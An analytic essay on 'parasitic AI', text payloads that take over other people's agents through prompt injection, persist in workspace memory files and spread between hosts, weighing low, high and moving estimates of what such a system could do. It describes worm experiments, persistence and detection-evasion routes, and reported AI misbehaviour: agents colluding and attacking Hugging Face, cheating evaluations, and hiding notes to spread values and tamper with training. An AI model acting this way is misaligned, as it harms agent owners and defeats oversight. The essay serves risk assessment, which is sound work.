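# How much could a rogue AI without its own weights accomplish?

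## What a rogue AI without its own weights is

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Discussions of how such a system might survive and spread usually involve the AI stealing a copy of its model from its developer's servers or running a copy on an unmonitored machine. But a rogue AI could also have no model of its own and consist only of text. Other people's AI agents would read the text as instructions and act on it, using models that their owners had rented for ordinary work. A *parasitic AI* is a rogue AI of this kind, and a *host* is a legitimate agent that acts on its instructions.

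How much a parasitic AI could do depends on how agents work, especially on what they keep from one day to the next.

### Models and agents

A language model consists mostly of numbers called *weights*. *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behavior. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes those models *open-weight*. The developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. A customer's program sends text over the internet, and the provider runs the model and returns its answer.

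A language model produces only text. An *agent* is a model combined with a program, called a framework, that turns some of that text into actions. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gained many users starting in late January 2026, is a convenient example because its design is public and fairly simple. An owner installs it on a laptop or a rented server, connects it to a model provider and to chat apps such as WhatsApp or Discord, and gives it jobs by message.

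OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the cycle an agent runs through. Suppose the owner asks the agent to move a dentist's appointment. The framework assembles a prompt from the request and some standing material, and sends it to the model. The model responds with a request to use a tool, such as the calendar. The framework opens the calendar, adds what it finds to the prompt and calls the model again. The next response might be an email to the dentist, and the one after that a short report to the owner. The loop then stops, and the framework saves a record.

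The model itself retains nothing between these calls. Anything it needs to consider must be in the prompt, and the prompt must fit in the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. According to OpenClaw's *Context*, the window has to hold the framework's rules, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far, the output of every command and the contents of every file the agent has opened.

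A *session* is one continuous run of an agent, after which the framework clears its working context. Its length depends on the job. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, a scheduled task gets a fresh session each time it runs, while a chat with the owner now continues by default until the owner resets it. When a long chat is about to fill the context window, the framework replaces the older part with a summary, so an agent can also lose context gradually within a session.

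An agent's memory between sessions is stored on disk. *Workspace files* are files that an agent reads when a session starts and can often edit. In OpenClaw they are plain text, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives each a purpose: AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona and boundaries, MEMORY.md holds long-term facts and decisions, and a dated file holds each day's notes. The standard text of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* tells the agent: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." It also directs the agent to revise AGENTS.md whenever it learns a lesson, so the agent writes part of its own instructions. The model has no other memory, and OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that "there is no hidden state".

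By default, OpenClaw loads at most 60,000 characters from these files, or roughly 10,000 English words. For most of the files, it loads no more than 20,000 characters each. An agent starts each session with only this text from the files, though it can search its older notes when it has a reason to. MEMORY.md is meant for private sessions with the owner and isn't loaded in group chats.

*Permissions* are the tools, accounts and credentials that an owner has given an agent. They vary enormously. One agent might only be able to read a calendar, while another can send email, run any command on its owner's computer and push code to a company's repository. Some restrictions are enforced, but others are only instructions. The standard AGENTS.md file includes an instruction to check with the owner before sending an email or posting in public, but the agent can edit that file. For hard limits, owners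 can use OpenClaw's approval settings, which make the framework wait for a human's consent, and sandboxing, which confines the agent's tools to a closed-off area. Sandboxing is optional, and without it the agent starts in its workspace folder but its tools can reach the rest of the machine.

An agent can also start work without a message from its owner. By default, OpenClaw prompts the agent every half hour so that it can check for new mail or upcoming appointments. Many sessions therefore run with nobody watching.

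### How text takes over an agent

When an agent reads a web page, the page's text goes into the same context window as the owner's request. The framework can label the page as outside material, as OpenClaw does. But the model still has to read the page to do its job, and no mechanism guarantees that it will treat the owner's words as orders and the page's words as information. *Prompt injection* exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them, using any passwords it already holds so that the attacker doesn't need to steal them. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes the result as the attacker assuming the authority of the model's owner.

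Restricting who can message the agent does not close this route. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that search results, emails, attachments and pasted code can all carry hostile instructions. The same page gives two very different measures of how well such attacks work. In a 2026 contest with 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%, where success meant that the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Newer models have since replaced both. But when a human attacker studies a defense and adapts to it, published success rates exceed 80% even against the best defenses. The contest rates are averages over a crowd's attempts, so they don't show what a persistent attacker with a particular target could do. How quickly a self-spreading text would find hosts would depend on how many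 agents read it and how alike they were, so neither measure gives that rate.

An injected instruction can include an order to pass the instruction on. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this in a laboratory with an email called Morris II. Its text made AI email assistants collect private details from their users' mail and copy the text into outgoing messages, where it took over other assistants.

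The *payload* is the text that carries a parasitic AI's instructions from one host to the next, and a *hop* is one transfer of it from an infected host to a new one. Lee and Tiwari built their version from four parts: an override of the agent's original task, a set of jobs for agents with different tools, an order to replicate, and a running note where each agent could add what it found. (They use "payload" only for the jobs; here it covers the whole text.) The running note lets the payload change along the way, because a host can add to it, shorten it or garble it before the next host reads it. *Drift* is the change in a payload's content as successive hosts rewrite it.

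A payload can travel by several routes. OpenClaw's *Security* notes that agents with its messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and from one chat service to another. Hosts can also communicate without addressing each other, through a *shared store*, which is any place outside the hosts that several of them can read and write, such as a code repository or a message board. One host might leave text there that another finds a week later.

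A payload that exists only in a host's context window disappears when the session ends. It lasts longer if the host copies it into a workspace file, because the framework then loads it at the start of later sessions, alongside the owner's genuine instructions. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) identifies this as the feature that makes current agents vulnerable to self-spreading text, because the text can stay in the agent's environment, return to the model's context and affect which tools it uses. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested this in practice. In response, OpenClaw now tracks where the contents of memory files came from and doesn't automatically load files it has recorded as untrusted into the context. This makes it harder for a payload to persist, but doesn't stop an agent from following an instruction in the same session in which it reads it.

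### Copying the text instead of the model

The term *personality self-replicators*, for agents that reproduce by copying text, appeared in March 2026. A handful of identity files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, since anyone can download the framework and thousands of agents use the same model through remote calls. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's guide to agents it has deployed, also attributes an agent's behavior to the text files and conventions of its workspace. An agent can therefore create a second copy of itself by uploading its identity files to another server, installing the framework there and connecting it to a model.

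OpenClaw's own instructions for moving an agent to a new computer are much the same: copy the workspace, point the configuration at it and check that the agent finds it. OpenClaw stores credentials outside the workspace and advises owners never to put them in it, so the new copy has the agent's character and notes but can't access a model or anyone's email until it gets credentials from somewhere else.

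The identity files come to about 50 kilobytes, while a model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. A slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would send the files in a fraction of a second and the weights in about nine days.

Copying weights also takes more skill than copying identity files, though the gap has narrowed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into vulnerable machines, install a model there and start a working copy of themselves. When the task was to copy the open-weight Qwen models, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and agents on GPT-5.4 in 33%. In the previous generation, Opus 4 succeeded in 6% and GPT-5 in none. The agents had to find a flaw in a web application, extract credentials and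 get a model server working on a machine powerful enough to run it. Qwen's weights are public, so an agent copying a closed model would also have to get the weights out of the developer's servers first. Copying identity files only requires uploading a file and following an installation guide.

The text can hold goals, contacts, passwords and advice, but not the competence of the model that wrote it. The same files will produce a more capable agent on a strong model than on a weak one.

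### Independent agents and parasites

A personality self-replicator still needs a model to run on, and it can get one in two ways. The first is to pay for access. An independent agent of this sort rents a server, holds an account with a model provider and covers its bills through honest work, donations or fraud. It chooses its model and decides when to run, but it leaves a trail of accounts and payments, and it stops if the money runs out or the provider closes the account.

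A parasitic AI, the subject here, takes the second way and lives inside agents that other people already run. The owners pay for the server and the model, so it has no bills and no account of its own for a provider to close. It also has very little control over its circumstances, because the owner picks the host model, grants the permissions, decides when the agent runs and can wipe the workspace at any time. The distinction between the two kinds is not perfectly clear, since a parasitic AI might use an owner's credit card to set up an independent copy, which would then face the problems of a paying customer.

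The contrast is sharper with the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which the researchers built and tested in isolation. It installs an open-weight model on captured machines that have a suitable graphics processor, and in week-long trials on a network of 33 machines it spread to about 20 on average. Because it runs its own model on stolen computing power rather than relying on other people's agents, it does not face the limits on a parasitic AI in the same way.

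Those limits concern intelligence, permissions and memory. A host reasons only as well as its *host model*, the language model it runs on, and the parasitic AI cannot improve that model. A host can act only through the tools, accounts and credentials that its owner has given it. When a session ends, the host keeps only what has been written down, and it can use those notes later only if they fit in a context window. The *capability ceiling* is the most a parasitic AI could accomplish within these limits.

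A parasitic AI could have many hosts at once, so it may be able to do much more than any single host can, though this is uncertain. A plan that took months would also be hard to carry out, because it would have to pass through many sessions and hops between hosts, and each agent would see only part of it and then forget that part. It is an open question whether anything could keep such a plan on course.

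## Three views of how much it could do

People who expect little from a parasitic AI and people who expect a great deal mostly agree about what a single host can do, but disagree about what happens when many limited agents act on the same text. The capability ceiling is low if each host's weaknesses carry over to the group, and high if hosts with shared notes can do things that none of them could do alone. A third view is that the ceiling depends on which agents people have deployed, and changes as those agents change.

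Hardly anyone has argued about parasitic AI specifically. Most of the relevant arguments are about agents that pay their own costs or agents inside a single company, and some apply to parasitic AI better than others.

Much of the recent debate concerns an incident in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages although the company had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story as one of successive AI "civilizations". The essayist Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute between readings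 like Patel's and a skeptical one, in which the incident resulted from badly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. OpenAI had launched the agents itself for its own tests, so they were not a parasitic AI, but they had shared notes and no manager in charge of them all.

### A low ceiling

The case for a low ceiling runs as follows.

1. A host reasons only as well as its host model, and a parasitic AI cannot improve that model.
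2. A host forgets whatever it has not written down when a session ends, and a goal gets more garbled each time a model restates it.
3. Hosts are hard to win and easy to lose, because capable models tend to refuse such instructions and owners can wipe an agent at any time.
4. Adding hosts multiplies these weaknesses and does nothing to correct them.

It follows that a parasitic AI could do roughly what one unreliable agent can do, in many places at once.

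The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (2026), gives the best-known argument for the second premise. He starts with the loop that every agent runs. The prompt grows with each step until it may confuse the model, so the agent's program works from summaries. The program can also hand a single step to a second loop, which starts with a short prompt and returns only its result. Newport writes that people who speak of an agent swarm are really describing a way of managing prompts.

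Newport describes a program that chains thousands of these prompts together and automatically executes every answer as "an extended game of actuated telephone". In the children's game, a whispered message changes as it passes down the line. Here each garbled version also triggers a real action, and he thinks the system will almost certainly pursue a distorted version of the goal its makers intended. He also doubts the written reasoning that OpenAI published from the incident, in which agents seemed to be plotting. Models sometimes write down reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer, and mentioning in a prompt that the model is an AI makes science-fiction themes more likely.

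On September 1, 2026, Newport added a correction. His description fits popular coding agents, where a main loop starts the others, but it had suggested that OpenAI launched a few loops that each built a swarm. Details in the METR report implied that OpenAI had instead run many hundreds of independent loops, apparently to get through many experiments at once, and that these loops delegated little or nothing. He added that OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model toward cooperation, which made the messages between loops less surprising.

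He left the telephone argument as it was, but the correction weakens it. With one main loop at the center, everything would depend on a single growing prompt, and the goal would get garbled there. Independent loops that leave notes for each other have no such central prompt. Keeping the conclusion would require showing that the notes get garbled too.

A reader commented under the essay that the outcome refuted Newport's argument, since the agents had settled on a few technical goals and pursued them intelligently and persistently. Another replied that the agents had still moved further and further from what OpenAI asked of them. Both can be right, because a chain of prompts can lose its owner's purpose and coherently pursue another. A parasitic AI isn't set back when a host forgets what its owner wanted. It fails only if its own goal is garbled too, and Newport doesn't distinguish the two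 cases. He does call the system that OpenAI built unreliable and dangerous, and he wants strict liability for the damage such systems do. His argument gives much more reason to doubt that these systems can carry out long strategies than to doubt that they can do damage.

The main experimental support for the third premise comes from Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), who built self-spreading ideas and tested them on groups of agents in *Mind Viruses*. They call the threat "real but currently limited". The ideas took some effort to construct, didn't work reliably across models and set-ups, and mostly failed against agents whose instructions included a brief warning. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at this kind of spread but no evidence that any had been very successful. They write that larger and more capable networks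 of agents may put pressure on the protections and allow more virulent strains to evolve.

Other support comes from replies to the forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), by the pseudonymous eggsyntax. The post is the source of that term for agents that reproduce by copying their text files. One reader, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, found it very passive. It never acted without asking permission, and half the time it checked in before doing even what its owner wanted. The reader thought a deliberate attempt to build a malicious self-perpetuating agent on a frontier model would fail because of the model's inclinations, not a lack of intelligence. Another reader had never seen a model decide to buy itself a web domain without being prompted to, and noted that developers train models to answer like helpful chatbots, not to preserve themselves. eggsyntax agreed with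 most of what the first reader wrote.

Several of the obstacles in these replies matter less to a parasitic AI. The first reader also expected the cost of frontier models to hold rogue agents back, and a third thought agents would struggle to open accounts because they would get stuck on the tests websites use to keep out bots. A parasitic AI uses accounts and models that its hosts' owners already have. It also doesn't need hosts that would try to spread without being prompted, because the payload supplies the prompt. But models' reluctance to do harm remains a problem, since each new host can refuse.

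Even the July incident partly supports this view. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents put much of their effort into trying to fool an automated scorer that they thought would read the records of their work, but OpenAI was not using one. Hundreds of agents acted on the same mistake, and having so many of them did not correct it.

Those who expect a high ceiling reject the fourth premise. People who expect the ceiling to move can accept the first premise, but they deny that we can infer much about the quality of next year's host models from today's. They also think the third premise is true of current agents but may not stay true.

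### A high ceiling

On the opposing view, the number of hosts changes what is possible.

1. Hosts with a shared store can divide up work and build on each other's results, so no host has to fit the whole job in its context window.
2. A group working this way can achieve things that none of its members could achieve alone.
3. Notes outlast the sessions in which hosts write them, and the notes most likely to survive are those that lead their readers to preserve them and pass them on.
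4. Safeguards designed for one agent at a time do not reliably restrain a group.

It follows that the population sets the ceiling, which could be far above what any single host can do.

Wijk and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the second premise. They judge that the agents reached several milestones that "even very long-lived agents of a similar capability level" would probably have missed on their own. This was partly because some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task. An agent working alone has little reason to run a test that ends its session, because it won't be there to use the result, but in a group other agents can use it. The group gains this advantage from numbers and communication, without any member becoming cleverer.

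The investigators' view of what single agents could have done was a judgment, not the result of a controlled comparison. They also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and warned that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. They reported that the coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. The group was also unusually well suited to working together, because roughly 95% of its members ran on the same internal model, many of them had the same problem to solve, and OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate. A parasitic AI would have to get agents with different owners, models and jobs to cooperate. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that groups can outperform their members than that a parasitic AI could assemble such a group.

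Replicators may add to one another's effects without deliberately working together. A reader of eggsyntax's post suggested that each replicator that establishes itself changes the environment, which may create openings for others, so their combined effect could be larger than studying them individually would show. eggsyntax agreed that they needed to be studied together and suggested borrowing tools from sociology and political science.

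Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, concluded that there are no good ways to understand or oversee what AI swarms are doing and what they are aiming at, which bears on the fourth premise. The investigation involved more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. Greenblatt half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because the investigators relied so heavily on AI tools, which were about as capable as the agents under study. A parasitic AI spread across many owners might be even harder to follow, because no one would have all the transcripts.

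Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws the related lesson that individually safe agents often don't form a safe group. In one of his examples, a hacking group got around a model's safeguards by splitting a cyber campaign among sub-agents. This partly answers the point about reluctant models, because a model that would refuse a whole job may accept a piece of it that looks harmless. But the hackers did the splitting themselves, so the example doesn't show that a payload could get its hosts to do the same.

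Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* states the third premise most fully. It considers a developer's own AI after it acquires long-term memory, a store of information that persists across many tasks. In the main example, the AI sometimes dislikes how the developer handles AI welfare. This usually has little effect, but occasionally one instance of the AI writes a prominent note about it in a memory that humans can't read, hoping to make later instances care more. As later instances read and add to the notes, a passing attitude could become a lasting value, strong enough to motivate the AI to secretly tamper with the training of future models.

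A selection effect makes this more likely than it may sound. An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to later instances, unlike one that cares only about its current task. Over many sessions, the memory may therefore fill up with influence-seeking values, even if they were rare at first. Tests before release could miss the problem because the AI would seldom show it at that stage, and simulating months of accumulated notes would be impractical. Redwood Research includes shared codebases and workplace chat among the possible forms of shared memory, so no special database is needed.

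If the argument is right, something like a parasitic AI could arise from just an agent with an unusual disposition and a place to write where other agents read, without an attacker or a cleverly written payload. But selection favors whatever gets copied, which may not be what the first writer wanted, so the argument gives more reason to expect the notes to last than the plans behind them.

Redwood Research itself calls the risk "currently speculative", with no clear concrete examples or clear idea of which kind of memory the values would spread through. It suggests that a developer could reset the AI to its initial state, split its memory into independent banks, or monitor the other copies with one that has no access to the memory. These remedies depend on one organization controlling every instance, and no one could reset all of a parasitic AI's hosts at once. But the hosts wouldn't start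 out with a common memory, so the payload would have to direct them to one.

The people most alarmed by the July incident go further, suggesting that a group of agents could keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company and recruit each new model. Such a group would control models, so it would no longer be a parasitic AI. People who take this possibility seriously see the limits on a parasitic AI mainly as obstacles it might one day overcome.

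Those who expect a low ceiling deny that the second premise holds in general, and Newport's telephone argument is a reason to doubt the third. Those who hold the moving-ceiling view accept that groups can outperform their members. They reject the second premise only if it means that groups can exceed what the host models make possible.

### A moving ceiling

A third argument makes the ceiling a property of the agents that people deploy.

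1. The host model does all the thinking and the owner's permissions cover all the acting, so together they set a bound on what any payload can achieve.
2. Selection and deliberate redesign can bring a population closer to that bound, but not past it.
3. Models keep improving, and owners keep giving agents more tools and less supervision.
4. Only a few providers offer models good enough for long tasks, and they can cut off harmful agents for as long as open-weight models lag behind.

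A rogue AI without its own weights could therefore accomplish at most a modest amount at first. That limit rises as models improve and get wider permissions, and it becomes harder to control when open-weight models catch up.

eggsyntax is the main source for the second and fourth premises. The post describes two processes that could improve a self-replicating agent. The agent can look for ways around whatever obstacle it meets, as it would with any task. In addition, agents whose files make them better at spreading will leave more copies, and a mutation can be as simple as a line that an agent adds to one of those files. Few other replicators combine the two. Computer viruses copy themselves easily but can't think about how to do it better. eggsyntax expects agents to become better at surviving and spreading, but only "within boundaries set by the capability levels of the underlying model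 or models".

According to a footnote to that sentence, an agent can be more capable than the model inside it, which makes the boundary less firm. This is plausible, because a model with tools and notes can finish jobs that it couldn't finish in a single answer. But if one agent's notes can add to what its model can do, notes shared by a thousand agents might add a good deal more, so accepting the footnote means moving some way toward the high-ceiling view.

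Eggsyntax compares the harm from these agents to that from computer viruses, which waste a lot of money and time and erode trust but do not threaten civilization. Viruses can also be hard to eradicate. In 2021 law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet malware and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. Eggsyntax expects the danger to grow as models improve, and thinks capable agents would eventually mostly find it better to steal weights or run open-weight models, because agents with their own models are much harder to shut down. Text-only replicators would remain in niches that are too small or offer too few resources for those agents.

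The post covers permissions in less detail, but Newport, who is in the opposite camp, provides that part of the third premise. He complains that AI companies keep connecting prompt loops to more powerful tools and leaving them unsupervised for longer. One of his readers added that everyday use of these systems is training everyone to supervise them less. If they are right, the ceiling on what a rogue AI could do could rise even in a year when models didn't improve.

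The fourth premise was eggsyntax's main reason for expecting limited harm from the first wave. As far as eggsyntax knew in March 2026, open-weight models were too far behind to do long tasks well. Any effective replicator would therefore depend on a handful of companies, which gave those companies "a very powerful point of intervention". Their ability to intervene would weaken once the population of agents became diverse enough.

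In another reply, eggsyntax was less confident that the companies could find the agents. Providers together process tens of trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, and successful agents would try to blend in. If a provider knew a distinctive passage that an agent always used, it could easily find the agent, but eggsyntax thought a reader had underestimated how hard it would be to identify such a passage.

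A parasitic AI's requests come from genuine customers whose agents do mostly legitimate work, so a provider can't close the accounts without hurting the victims. But if many hosts copy a payload word for word, the same passage appears in many customers' prompts, and only the provider sees all of those prompts and could notice the repetition. A parasitic AI also can't move to another provider when one blocks it, because the host's owner chooses the model.

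Supporters of a high ceiling reject the second premise because they think a group can exceed the bound by organizing. Supporters of a low ceiling can accept that models will improve and still doubt that this helps a parasitic AI, because a better model may also be better at recognizing and refusing a payload. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that frontier models were generally less susceptible, with some exceptions.

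### The forecasts for 2026

In a March 2026 reply, eggsyntax estimated a less than 20% chance that self-replicating agents would cause serious harm during the year. The estimate excluded scams that humans initiate, including "rugpulls", in which a cryptocurrency's promoters disappear with the money. eggsyntax said the estimate had changed quickly over the previous month and would probably change again.

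Others forecast different things. One reader gave even odds that such replicators would appear at all by the end of the year, and expected the first ones to be bad at the scams they would mostly run. The programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) wrote on March 5, in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, that she was convinced of the title's claim. She cited a recent attack in which someone compromised the software package cline so that it installed OpenClaw, with full access, on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone detected it. She noted that this was not quite a worm. A worm could appear on her schedule and still do too little damage to count against eggsyntax's forecast.

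With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the forecast looks likely to hold. The July incident did real harm, but OpenAI had started the agents and was paying for them, and they spread by recruiting each other to a message board, not by copying themselves to new servers. Guan and colleagues built a working AI worm but kept it in a closed network. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook and found attempts but no great success. eggsyntax's post says that an agent doing nothing visibly harmful wouldn't stand out, so a quiet replicator might have escaped notice. The forecast was also only for agents that pay their own way, so a year without serious harm from them is only weak evidence about parasitic AI.

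The premise about open-weight models has held up less well. The reader who found OpenClaw passive expected open-weight models to match March's frontier models within six to nine months, a period that ends this December. The reader argued that anyone could then remove a model's safety training and run it on their own machines, so the model's reluctance would no longer be much protection. The worm from Guan and colleagues partly supports this, because it ran on an open-weight model. Providers may already have less control than when eggsyntax described it. How much that helps a parasitic AI depends on how many owners choose open-weight models for their agents.

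### Where the views part

Five questions divide the three views.

1. Can many hosts working together solve problems that the best of them could not solve alone?
2. Do the permissions of separate hosts add up to powers that no single owner granted?
3. Can notes in workspace files and shared stores do the work of a continuous memory?
4. Does a plan keep its meaning as one host after another copies the payload, or does drift turn it into something else?
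5. Does a parasitic AI lose hosts as its instructions become more harmful, because models refuse them and owners notice?

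## Can many hosts together outthink the best one?

The intelligence available to a parasitic AI could mean what its best host can do, what its typical host can do, or what all its hosts can do together. The best host matters most when one host has to do a job from start to finish, provided the payload can reach that host and get it to obey. If a job needs many hosts, the typical host matters more. Experiments with ordinary agents give some idea of when a group can do better than its best member.

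### How capable the hosts are

The usual measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. METR uses more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The experts start with little background on each task, as a new contractor would, which puts them in much the same position as a host that has just read a payload.

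*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

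Cheating makes the numbers even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. According to R&D World, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The higher ones are still relevant here, since a parasitic AI may benefit from a host that gets results by breaking the rules.

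Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially. It gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months. At that pace, February's 12-hour horizon would have grown to nearly 70 hours by December, or almost two working weeks, but this only extrapolates from an uncertain estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

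Agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmarks implied that on September 1 the best model could complete tasks 26.7 hours long 80% of the time. At the same success rate, the implied task length was about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data (133 times shorter) and 9 minutes in Google's (177 times shorter). Critics objected that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including those two, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

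A parasitic AI would have to do both well-defined and messy work. Finding a flaw in a program is a well-defined problem, and a host can check the answer. Working out what it could use a stranger's accounts and files for is more like the messy work that agents do badly.

These figures are for the strongest models, and the typical host would be weaker. Owners pay for every call, so they have a reason to use cheaper models for routine jobs. Some owners run open-weight models, the best of which are months behind the best closed ones. If horizons double every four months, a model eight months behind has a quarter of the best model's horizon.

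Tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the strongest models may also be the hardest to take over. The limit on a rogue AI's capability therefore depends on the best model that will obey it, which may not be the best one deployed. A strong model might also do most of a job but refuse the one step that needed its ability. Still, if enough agents read the payload, a few strong hosts may be among those taken over, and some jobs need only one.

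### Groups against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups of up to four. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the best of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All agents had the same tools and instructions. Single agents and groups had the same total budget, so an agent working alone could take more steps than any member of a group.

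In one arrangement, the agents discussed the task as equals. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and combined the results. In a third, the agents had no contact, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. The table gives a single agent's average success rate on five of the six benchmarks, and the percentage by which each kind of group raised or lowered it.

| Task | Single agent | Equals in discussion | With a coordinator | No contact |
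|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +74.5% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −5.4% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −41.5% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

On the sixth benchmark, which involved command-line tasks, groups whose agents had no contact with each other gained 1.7%, and groups with a coordinator lost 19.2%. Across all the tasks and arrangements, using a group resulted in an average loss of 0.3%.

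The financial tasks show how a group can do better than a single agent. To assess a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' results until the end. A single agent has to do this research in sequence, and it tended to run out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

The Minecraft tasks were quite different. To make a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. When a group tried this, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between them used up budget they needed for thinking.

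Messages also lose information. An agent working alone can see its whole record, up to the limit of its context window, while members of a group have to compress what they pass on. This does little harm if the parts of a job are independent, but more if each step depends on the details of the last one, because the next agent then needs nearly all the information the previous agent had.

Groups also tended to help less once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room for improvement and coordination still added overhead. The office tasks were a partial exception, and the researchers' full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. But if the tendency holds, better host models will make groups less useful for today's tasks and more useful for harder ones that single agents mostly fail.

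The same experiment offers some evidence that a group of weaker models can beat a stronger one. On the financial tasks, Google's models averaged 28% alone and 74% in groups with a coordinator, while OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone. These figures are averages over models of different sizes, so they don't show that a group of weak models would beat GPT-5, but they do count against the idea that the host model sets a hard limit on what a group can achieve. On the Minecraft tasks, Anthropic's models scored lower in groups, falling from 68% alone to 31% in their worst kind of group.

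Unlike these groups, a parasitic AI wouldn't have to divide a fixed amount of thinking among its hosts, because each new host brings its own budget, which the owner pays for. This should reduce the losses, but each step would still have to wait for the previous one to finish. The groups also had at most four members, which the researchers had set up to work together. The results are therefore weak evidence about hundreds of agents like those in the July incident, or about hosts that must fit the work around the jobs their owners give them.

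Whether the agents have an owner could matter too. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers derived their rules about group size from tests without users. It concludes that when agents do serve users, the burden of proof "lies with the multi-agent design".

Extra hosts help most with work that can be divided. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand hosts with one-hour horizons could solve all the math problems in about the time one host needs for one of them, but they might never finish the debugging.

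### Why copies fail together

More hosts also allow more attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. If the attempts were independent, six attempts would all fail on only one task in 64, and a parasitic AI could solve nearly anything by trying often enough.

METR runs each agent six times on each task, and all six runs often have the same result. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the horizon of an agent running on GPT-5, that agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results were mixed on the rest. Extra copies could therefore raise the share of tasks solved from about half to about two thirds, but they would do little for the tasks on which every attempt failed.

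Copies of a model have the same weights, so they lack the same knowledge, tend to try the same approach first, and fail on the same problems. The randomness in how a model picks its words can lead one copy to a different approach, but it seldom supplies knowledge that none of them has. Every host also starts from the payload's description of the problem, so an error in it can mislead them all. In July, hundreds of agents made the same mistake of trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist.

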